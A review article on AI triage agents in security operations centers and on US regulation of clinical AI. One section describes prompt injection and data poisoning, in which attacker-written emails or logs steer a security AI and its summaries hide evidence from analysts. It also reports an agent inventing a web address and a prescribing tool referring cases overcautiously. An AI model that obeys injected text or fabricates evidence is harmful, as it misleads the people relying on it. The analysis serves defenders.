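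Mixing would also help because malicious emails are rare among closed cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious and the agent classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would close 740 emails, 20 of them malicious, or one in 37. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that people, including trained radiologists and airport security staff, miss targets far more often when targets are rare, and that this effect is difficult to reduce. A reviewer who sees only closed cases might therefore do worse than the analysts in the trial, if malicious emails were more common in the analysts' queues.

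In the same example, the agent flags 260 emails, 80 of them malicious. If the team adds a random tenth of the closed cases, analysts receive 334 emails, of which about 82, or roughly one in four, are malicious. This gives them more reason to stay alert. But they lose the agent's explanations for the flagged emails, at least until they have given their own answers, and so lose some of the time saved. A team could limit the loss by running the blind queue for only part of the day.

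Such a sample would catch only about 2 of the 20 wrongly closed emails, and it could easily catch none. Its main use is to measure the agent's error rate over weeks or months, as a hospital might audit a screening tool.

Tsegai and colleagues suggest calculating how often a dismissed alert really is harmless. In the example, that figure is a reassuring 97% (720 of the 740 closed emails), even though the agent has closed one attack in five. They therefore also report the share of attacks that the system wrongly dismisses. To estimate that share, a team needs to know how many attacks it missed as well as how many it found.

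If the audit finds too many missed attacks, the team could let the agent close only the clearest cases and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* says alert filters usually aim to suppress the smallest possible share of attacks while still removing a set proportion of alerts. The survey recommends cautious thresholds and some measure of the software's uncertainty because a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. Requiring the filter to remove a smaller proportion of alerts would leave analysts with more harmless emails, but it would also let the filter pass on more of the doubtful ones.

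Microsoft has since extended the agent beyond email to certain cloud and identity alerts, such as signs of cryptocurrency mining or of attempts to guess passwords across many accounts. The product page cites the agent's results in controlled evaluations, but the trial tested only phishing. An analyst judging a suspicious command on a server needs different evidence from one reading a fake DocuSign notice, and may follow the agent's wrong verdicts more or less often. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (November 2026) reported that Microsoft's Alert Triage Agent was generally available and that security teams would have to approve high-impact actions. Wrongly closing an alert can keep an analyst from ever seeing the attack, even though closing an alert may look like a low-impact action.

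## AI assistants and agents in working security teams

In the phishing trial, Microsoft knew which emails were malicious and could count every missed attack. A working SOC has no confirmed answers to check its decisions against. After analysts close a ticket (the record of an alert and its investigation), they may never learn whether they were right unless an attack comes to light later. Studies of live work can therefore show how analysts use AI, but rarely whether the resulting decisions are correct.

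### An assistant built inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork at a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students joined as tier 1 analysts, worked regular shifts and then built an AI agent, the Companion, for the most repetitive part of the job.

Analysts spent most of their time copying information from one system to another and little of it judging alerts. For a typical alert, an analyst checks the outside address against databases of known threats, searches the logs for the university computer that contacted it, identifies the device, and finds its owner. Each lookup depends on the one before. The Companion runs the same sequence and drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence. The analyst can ask it questions, rerun it with different instructions or ignore it before filing the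 final report.

The Companion's LLMs run on a machine inside the SOC, so details of the network and its users stay there. The Companion can look things up but can't close tickets, block traffic or change any system. Banstola and colleagues say that a failed run therefore only wastes an investigation. That is true of the Companion's own actions, but an attacker could stay in the network if an analyst accepts a wrong "benign" verdict.

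For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion on real tickets. In the first month, they used it on three tickets. Its early reports described the results of each lookup in words, and analysts did not want to rely on a description that the model might have made up. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each lookup page, as analysts did in their own reports. In the last four weeks, analysts used the Companion on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Growing familiarity and a better report layout may also have contributed to the increase.

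The screenshots saved analysts from repeating the work, but they show only that a lookup took place and what it returned, not that it was relevant or that the conclusion follows from it. Similarly, citations in the dermatology experiment made some physicians more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets. Three analysts handled 100 of these. The analysts used the draft word for word on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on 10. The median similarity between draft and report was 96.7%, but even a report written from scratch scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and computers.

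Analysts kept the Companion's text more often than its verdicts, using at least some of the text on 91% of tickets but filing the same verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action, often leaving the rest of the draft almost unchanged. The full comparison of verdicts can be calculated from the published counts.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
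|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned the same service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Using it looks odd in isolation, but students at this university do so routinely, and the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

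On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear AI error. In that case, a university computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to an example of such malware for reference. The Companion reported that malware as if it were on the computer, although its search of the computer's activity had found no sign of it.

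The researchers regard the other six as judgment calls. Five were about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The two sides may have been answering different questions, since a blocked attack is malicious in intent but leaves the analyst with nothing to do. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, use separate labels for successful attacks and failed attempts, which would have removed some of this ambiguity.

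The Companion also once named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. It had made up the address to fit the pattern in the alert. The analyst found out only by asking where the address came from.

### Why agreement does not show that either is right

In all seven open conflicts, the Companion raised an alarm and the analyst dismissed it. Analysts lowered 34 of its verdicts and raised only two, both from "uncertain" to "malicious". They never changed a "benign" verdict. The Companion may have been right about all 38 tickets it marked "benign", but the same pattern would appear if analysts had stopped checking those tickets carefully, as seems to have happened with the cleared emails in the phishing trial.

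Banstola and colleagues say that the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before deciding, so they were not independent judges of accuracy. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

Agreement is a poor measure even without that influence, because most tickets are harmless. Two people who each flagged a random 1% of tickets would agree on about 98% of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tickets are attacks, an AI wrongly clears five of them, and the analyst accepts every verdict. The AI and the analyst then agree on all 1,000 tickets but miss half the attacks.

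Vendors nevertheless advertise how often analysts agree with their software. The security company Stellar Cyber reported that analysts and its triage software reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time in customer trials, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*. The software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives and escalated 1,875. The article gives no figure for attacks among the closed alerts. If 20 of them had been attacks and the analysts had accepted those closures, the agreement rate would be the same.

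Having an AI check its own work does not solve the problem either. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. The separate judge in their own design corrected 31 mistakes and introduced none.

### What a 97% detection rate means when attacks are rare

Researchers can create an answer key by staging the attacks themselves. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and tested their own investigation agent. They took 129 patterns from past incidents, replayed them in test cloud accounts and used an LLM to generate variations, which security engineers reviewed. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless.

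The agent recognized 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, so it missed 14 attacks and raised 85 false alarms. About 84% of the cases it flagged were attacks, but 60% of all the benchmark's cases were attacks, an unusually high base rate. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 alerts at other base rates.

| Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Flagged alerts that are real |
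|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58,260 of 60,000 | 10,640 | 85% |
| 10% | 9,710 of 10,000 | 23,940 | 29% |
| 1% | 971 of 1,000 | 26,334 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | about 10 of 10 | 26,597 | 0.04% |

The last row uses a base rate from a real SOC. Yang and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts at a US supercomputing center from 2018 to 2022 and linked 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At the benchmark's error rates, analysts there would read about 2,700 flagged alerts for each one linked to a successful attack. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so the agent would pass roughly 6,400 to 36,000 to analysts each day.

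That is a harsh test, because few teams would run a full investigation on every raw alert. Simpler filters usually come first and raise the share of real attacks among the remaining alerts. The AWS cases came from incident response records, where real attacks are presumably much more common. The 1% row may be closer to what an agent would face if it did first triage after some filtering. Even at that rate, the agent would close about 73% of the alerts and miss 3% of the real attacks, but 96% of the alerts it escalated would be harmless.

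An agent can also miss an alert without missing the attack behind it. The 0.01% at the supercomputing center comes to about 11,500 alerts for 11 attacks, and one break-in that Yang and colleagues describe set off more than 1,000. An agent would have to dismiss all of those alerts to miss that break-in completely. This would be very unlikely if its mistakes were random, but an agent that misreads one alert may misread similar ones in the same way. Network alerts also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks, so an agent that starts from those alerts can't find such attacks, however well it investigates.

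Some of the benchmark's totals do not match its breakdown by attack type. The rates by type imply about 100 false alarms, not the reported 85, which would put the share of harmless cases dismissed at 69%. The agent did worst on harmless cases that looked like someone running a malicious file, dismissing only 48% of them. The cloud activity log it relied on doesn't record what happens inside a server.

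Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced human analysts, who they say detect 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures to "SOC operational data" without identifying the data or saying how many people or alerts they cover. No analysts worked through the 794 cases. It is also unclear how anyone established the human detection rate, since a SOC's records include a missed attack only if someone later discovered it. The benchmark therefore can't show that the agent is better than people at this work.

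One agent's score is also a poor guide to another's. The five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested did far worse, though on different cases. Buyers need results for the actual product, preferably on their own alerts.

### What security staff fear, and why they adopt AI anyway

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Participants included analysts, engineers, managers and staff who test defenses by attacking them. Each rated five risks of using LLMs, and over-reliance ranked highest, above invented content. Participants worried most that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and let a real attack through. Some admitted that they did not always check the output.

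Participants blamed this mainly on people and working conditions. One manager described how it could happen gradually when the AI works well, someone skips a check to save time, and skipping becomes a habit, until the AI is making the decisions even though no one chose to let it. Participants also pointed to fatigue, time pressure and explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong.

Many participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This would reduce missed attacks if analysts checked carefully. But it would also give analysts more harmless alerts to read, and participants named heavy workloads as a reason people stop checking.

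Despite these fears, many were keen to adopt the tools. They felt that competitors and attackers were already using AI and that they had to keep up. They trusted LLMs most with summaries and reports, and many thought incident analysis was not yet feasible. That view may soon be out of date, because the interviews began in January 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then.

They often worked without the protections they recommended. Nearly all mentioned letting the model look up the organization's documents and data before it answers, but only one used this. Almost all agreed that running models on the organization's own systems would reduce the risk of leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC.

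The study shows what practitioners believe, not how often these failures happen. All the participants had used LLMs and volunteered to talk about them. The researchers also chose the five risks, so the ranking doesn't show how over-reliance compares with dangers not on the list.

### When the attacker writes the evidence

Participants repeatedly raised the concern that attackers would deceive or take over the AI, a danger that Thurner and colleagues had left off the list. A security tool reads material that attackers can influence, such as emails, files and logs of their own activity. An LLM may treat text in that material as instructions rather than as evidence, a problem known as prompt injection. Attackers might also corrupt the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning.

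Medical AI can receive false information too, for example from a patient who wants a particular drug. But attackers, unlike diseases, can adapt to a detector, so an agent that detects 97% of a mixed set of attacks does not necessarily have a 97% chance of detecting the next one. If attackers learn what kind of attack the agent misses, they can keep using that kind, and it may also work against other organizations with the same product.

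Human review gives less protection here than it might seem to, because an analyst who reads only the AI's summary sees only the AI's interpretation of the attacker's material. If the attacker has misled the AI, the summary may leave out the details that would have made the analyst suspicious. The analyst needs access to the original evidence and a reason to look at it.

The AI is also a valuable target, because it often has access to many systems. One of Thurner and colleagues' participants, whose job is to test defenses, had found a misconfigured AI assistant that exposed all employees' salaries. Another said that running the model on the organization's own server does not remove the threat, and wanted plans for responding to attacks on the AI. Read-only access, like the Companion's, limits what an attacker who takes control of the agent could do, but it doesn't stop the agent from giving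 a wrong verdict or revealing what it can read.

Researchers have done little to measure how well defensive tools withstand deception. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* calls this a critical and underexplored weakness, and notes that studies of alert filters in real use seldom report any of the common defenses. It does list one attack-detection system, R-CAID, whose developers tested it both with and without simulated deception. R-CAID scored 0.99 in ordinary tests and 0.94 against simulated deception, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most products have no published score for how they perform against deception.

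### How much teams delegate, and what beginners learn

Companies that sell AI for SOCs commissioned several of the 2026 surveys on its use, and they benefit when adoption looks widespread. The results also differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in a survey commissioned by the vendor Strike48, 74% of 534 security and IT leaders said they had deployed AI agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that another vendor, Dropzone AI, found 39% of respondents using AI in full production. "Deployed" can include a small pilot, which may explain part of the gap. The rise in Strike48's figure since May could reflect a change in who answered the survey.

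Most teams in the Strike48 survey still limit what agents may do. Of those surveyed, 47% had people approve actions in advance or carry them out themselves, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 30% allowed them high or full autonomy. These figures describe policy, and a person who approves an action may not examine it closely.

The Dropzone AI survey found that security teams never investigate 55% of alerts, and that only 2% of organizations fully investigate every one. Dropzone sells automated investigation, so it has a reason to publicize such numbers, but the 55% figure is close to the earlier estimate of nearly half. An agent that misses some attacks could still be an improvement for alerts that nobody would otherwise read, but it has to meet a higher standard if it replaces careful human triage.

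The vendor Swimlane commissioned a survey of 500 security professionals and leaders whose organizations use AI, and 92% were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*). The survey did not test whether they could, and analysts in the phishing trial often missed attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Such confidence could even worsen over-reliance if people who trust themselves to notice errors see less need to look for them.

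In the same Swimlane survey, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. Handling routine alerts is tedious, but it teaches beginners what normal activity looks like. Job satisfaction was almost the same whether people said AI had helped their skills or held them back, so a manager can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem. Some 37% expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs, and 10% expected fewer chances for junior analysts to gain experience.

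In the Strike48 survey, 42% of employers were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise agents, and 30% were hiring more beginners. Supervising an agent requires the judgment that analysts used to develop by investigating alerts themselves. The university SOC avoided this problem in its study by giving the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience. One of them later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A SOC that gave such a tool to every new recruit would need another way to teach the work.

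### Time saved and attacks missed

The university study has some of the best available timing data, but they are rough. The three main users took a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes from loading a ticket into the Companion to closing it. Nobody had timed their work without the Companion, so the researchers used the analysts' own estimates for comparison.

| Analyst | Median with the Companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
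|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20 to 30 for complex ones |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the Companion saved analysts 30% to 50% of their time on tickets. The first two analysts' figures fit that estimate, though the tickets they chose may have been easier than average. The third analyst's figures could reflect time saved on complex tickets or time lost on routine ones. The recorded times also include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was.

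Closing tickets faster helps a team stop attacks faster only if analysts spend the saved time on real incidents. At the supercomputing center, staff detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the same day but took an average of 53 days to investigate them. Saving ten minutes on each harmless ticket would not by itself shorten those investigations. Stellar Cyber claims that its software saves each analyst 19 minutes an hour, but that is the vendor's own measurement, and it doesn't show how analysts use the time.

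Independent figures on missed attacks are even harder to find. The survey of alert-screening research covers 87 core studies, but only a small number tested a system in a working SOC. One of those systems, a filter from 2021, had a recall of 99.6% for highly critical alerts at a single organization, though one of its developers also co-wrote the survey. The filter used older machine-learning methods, so its results are weak evidence about LLM agents that decide for themselves what to look up.

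Most SOCs do not collect the data that would fill this gap. In the SANS survey, which had commercial sponsors, the number of incidents handled was the most common measure for the tenth year running, reported by 70% of respondents. Crowley points out that this count measures how busy a team is, but not whether it caught the right threats or did so early enough. A team could find out what its AI misses by staging harmless attacks on its own network and counting how many the AI and the analysts escalate.

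## When clinical AI needs approval in the United States

A security team can usually buy an AI triage tool that no regulator has examined. American hospitals can buy some clinical software this way too, but other software needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The requirement depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. AI that prescribes drugs by itself does so without this check, and Utah has set aside some of its licensing rules to try it.

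### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

In 2016, Congress took some medical software out of the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by a law firm, lists four criteria that decision support must meet to qualify:

- Images and signals. The software is not meant to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment that records signals.
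- Information. It is meant to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
- Recommendations. It is meant to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- Independent review. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

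Decision support software that meets all four criteria can be sold without premarket review by the regulator. Software that fails any of them can count as a medical device. The evidence its developer needs then depends largely on its risk class, which ranges from Class I (low) to Class III (high).

The criteria are broad, so a lot depends on how the FDA interprets them. Its current interpretation is in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which replaced a 2022 version. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Katten notes in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*.

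The biggest change concerns tools that give a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives where clinical guidelines identified one best treatment. The FDA now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules against that software. Such a tool may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change this policy without asking Congress.

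The FDA has not said how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate, as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out. That is a medical judgment, and a tool that gets it wrong would hide a reasonable alternative from the clinician. But the old rule was not clearly safer, because the US radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses were at higher risk of following wrong advice.

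Under the guidance, some risk scores can also stay outside device regulation. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, another law firm's summary, gives the example of software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. Such software becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs.

### What independent review assumes

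The independent-review criterion concerns whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians see and judge the reasons for its recommendations. This is a reasonable aim, because a clinician who can judge why the software recommends a drug should be able to stop a mistake from reaching the patient. However, the criterion's full wording, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, does not require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A developer could meet it by displaying the relevant guideline and patient data, even if most users never read them.

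The criterion also assumes that the basis shown for a recommendation is the real one. This is usually true of simple rules, such as a warning about two drugs that interact. But an LLM produces its explanation in much the same way as its answer, so it can give a persuasive reason for a wrong recommendation or leave out the factor that decided it. The clinician then needs enough knowledge to see the flaw, and people often consult such tools because they lack that knowledge.

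The FDA gives the most weight to whether clinicians have time to review a recommendation. It treats software as a device if clinicians must respond immediately, and gives 24 hours as an example. A clinician treating a suspected stroke has no time to read the evidence behind a recommendation, so the recommendation may in effect become the decision.

Cooley calls this controversial, because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. It also objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That criticism is fair, but newer trials support the concern. In the GPT-4o trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had about 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. If physicians miss errors under those conditions, excluding emergencies does not make their review reliable.

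The 24-hour example also concerns how soon the patient needs a decision, which can differ greatly from how long the clinician has to make it. A repeat prescription for high blood pressure might safely wait a week, but a doctor with a long list of them may spend only a few seconds on each. A tool for that task could meet the criterion because the disease progresses slowly, even though the clinic is too busy for anyone to review the tool's advice. But a stricter rule on time would require premarket review for more emergency tools and could delay some that save lives.

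### A note-writer, a treatment recommender and an image reader

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of tool discussed earlier. The FDA decides real cases from the details of each product.

| | Note-writer | Treatment recommender | Image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts a note from a recorded visit | Suggests a drug, using the patient's record and guidelines | Scores a mammogram for cancer risk |
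| Analyzes a medical image or signal? | No | No | Yes |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment? | No | Yes | Supports a diagnosis |
| Can the clinician review the basis? | Only against memory of the visit | Yes, if the tool shows the data and guideline it used | Partly, by looking at the image |
| Likely result | Not a device | Not a device, unless the advice is urgent | Device |

A note-writer that only records a visit gives no advice, so it is not decision support and is unlikely to count as a device. This leaves a gap, because a dose wrongly halved in a note can harm a patient as much as a bad recommendation can. If the product also suggests a diagnosis, it has to meet the four criteria. Covington describes an example from the 2026 guidance in which software drafts a report summary from a radiologist's findings and proposes a specific diagnosis. The FDA may use enforcement discretion here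 if a clinician is involved and the software does not analyze the image itself.

Software that recommends treatment can most easily stay outside device regulation. Kenya's AI Consult, for example, works from the typed record and national guidelines, and gives a reason for each alert. In the United States, its yellow alerts might well be exempt. Its red alerts are harder to classify because they concern safety-critical problems that the clinician should deal with before the patient leaves. The FDA regulates software by function, so one product could contain some functions that need FDA permission and others that don't.

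AI that interprets medical images needs approval however well its output is explained. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA has granted "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, both of which draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. The status is meant to speed up development and review, but does not allow the products to be sold. Their drafts might read just like those of the documentation tool in Covington's example, but that tool is used after a radiologist has examined the image and reached a view.

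That is a good reason to treat images and text differently, but images are not always harder to check. A radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the software, while a family doctor who gets advice about an unfamiliar drug may have only the on-screen explanation to check it against.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

None of the four criteria directly concerns how much harm wrong advice could do to a patient. The FDA gave the severity of harm more weight in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI, such as LLMs, that produces new text, images or other content.

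On its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will have to provide. The FDA also does not address whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA's digital health center, has said that formal guidance is the goal, but it could take a long time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Around the time the new paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

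The FDA proposes to judge risk on a grid that combines what the software does with what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. The software may inform, direct someone toward an action, act under a health professional's supervision, or act alone. These invented examples show how the two factors combine.

| What the software does | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
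| Informs | Explains how to apply an acne cream | Explains the warning signs of a stroke |
| Directs | Tells a patient which acne cream to try | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to the hospital |
| Acts under supervision | Drafts a vitamin D renewal for a physician to approve | Drafts a blood thinner renewal for a physician to approve |
| Acts alone | Sends the vitamin D renewal to the pharmacy | Sends the blood thinner renewal to the pharmacy |

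Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with an established standard for medical devices that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to stop a mistake, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Autonomy is therefore a stand-in for the chance that an error causes harm, but an imperfect one, because supervision lowers that chance only if the supervisors catch errors.

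Conversations are also hard to place on the grid. A patient might start by asking what a drug does and end up asking whether to stop taking it, so a tool meant to give information ends up giving directions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering how to test whole conversations and whether a line such as "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive. Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong answer, so the same text could carry more risk when a patient reads it.

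According to Covington, the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. A company can therefore work out roughly how risky its product looks, but not what the FDA would require of it.

### Testing software in the way doctors are tested

The FDA is also considering a new approach to premarket review, modeled on how doctors qualify. Traditional device testing checks whether a product performs as expected under defined conditions. Such testing is difficult when users can type anything and the same question can produce different answers. Clinicians pass examinations and then practice under supervision. The FDA points out that they are "not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter", as quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI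 Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026).

For software, the first part would be benchmarking, or running the product on standard sets of test questions and cases. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* suggests that these tests might check, for example, whether the product recognizes an emergency, keeps to its stated purpose and explains when its answers are uncertain.

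The second part, clinical confirmation, would check whether good results carry over to real care. Lenz lists several methods the FDA has in mind: running the product on past patients' data, having clinicians judge its answers, using actors trained to play patients, carrying out a study with real patients, or running the product silently during real visits, without showing anyone the output. Penda's silent runs of AI Consult helped reveal that clinicians at first were not acting on its alerts, which benchmarking could not have shown.

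The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can assume that someone who diagnoses a difficult case correctly will not make an absurd mistake on an easy one, but this is less safe to assume of an LLM. A model can also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. Lenz raises the more practical objection that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for checks device makers already do, and that the FDA has not explained how a company should set the pass mark for a product whose answers vary.

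Many products will also run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company makes and updates. The device maker would have to test the finished product, but a later update to the model could change how the product behaves. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could cite it with permission. The FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra checks but doesn't propose separate rules for them.

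### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

The Kenyan trial shows why this is attractive. Few developers could recruit the 100,000 or more patients needed to measure rare harms before selling a product, but a widely used one reaches that many quickly.

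Under this approach, the first patients bear risks that earlier testing might have found. Monitoring depends on someone noticing the errors. A patient who reacts badly to a drug will probably complain, but one whose disease the software missed may not know for months. The FDA would also need the power to act on what it learns. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority, and according to Mondaq's analysis, the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new laws.

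The FDA has suggested this kind of trade before, in a guidance document that allowed it to authorize some devices while questions about their effectiveness remained and to use later data to answer them. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Business groups broadly liked the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written with input from device makers, AI developers and health systems, calls the grid a meaningful advance and supports using it to decide how much evidence a product needs. The Chamber wants the FDA not to call software a "device" unless it meets the legal definition. It also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay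 useful products and discourage investment.

The American Medical Association also wants oversight to depend on risk, so the main disagreement is over who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the devices are best placed to evaluate them.

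There is a good case for this, since a developer can find failures that no single physician would notice. But the independent-review criterion lets a developer avoid device regulation by designing its product so that the clinician can check the advice, and the developer can then argue that any mistake was the clinician's decision. The Chamber also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. The more the rules rely on that oversight, the harder it becomes for physicians to argue that they aren't responsible for an error they missed.

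In November 2026, the AMA set out a scheme that divides responsibility more widely, which Vaidya (2026) describes in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Physicians, developers and healthcare organizations would each be responsible for their own part, because much of how an AI tool is built and used is outside a physician's control. This seems to match how errors happen more closely. If a model recommends the wrong dose, the developer may have tested it poorly, the hospital may have allowed only two minutes per patient, and the physician may have ignored an obvious warning. Making any one of them fully responsible would give the other two less reason to be careful.

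The FDA decides what a manufacturer must show before and after selling a device, but if a patient sues, a court decides who pays, usually under state law.

### Utah's pilots

Responsibility is most disputed when no clinician sees the decision before it takes effect. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that these pilots last up to 12 months, that the office can extend each one twice, and that taking part does not mean the state endorses the product. The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne treatment and physical therapy.

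Utah reached its first prescribing agreement, with the company Doctronic, in October 2025. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

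Software like this does not seem to qualify for the federal exemption for decision support, because it does not give its recommendation to a health professional. Yet Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the FDA told Politico the matter was outside its purview. In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that the agency had signaled no plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's office, said of such products that "maybe you could call them devices", and that the state was handling its own responsibilities.

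Utah's medical licensing board objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of protest (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), and the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued mainly that a prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient's condition, other drugs or test results may have changed. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made the same argument. The state replied that physicians were still approving every renewal. It kept the pilot but later removed two drugs from it, butalbital and flecainide.

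### Doctronic's first results

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

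At those rates, in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, the software would renew a prescription that a physician would want to look into first. Physicians protect those patients as long as they approve every renewal, but once the software can send renewals directly, those 65 would go to the pharmacy without a physician's review.

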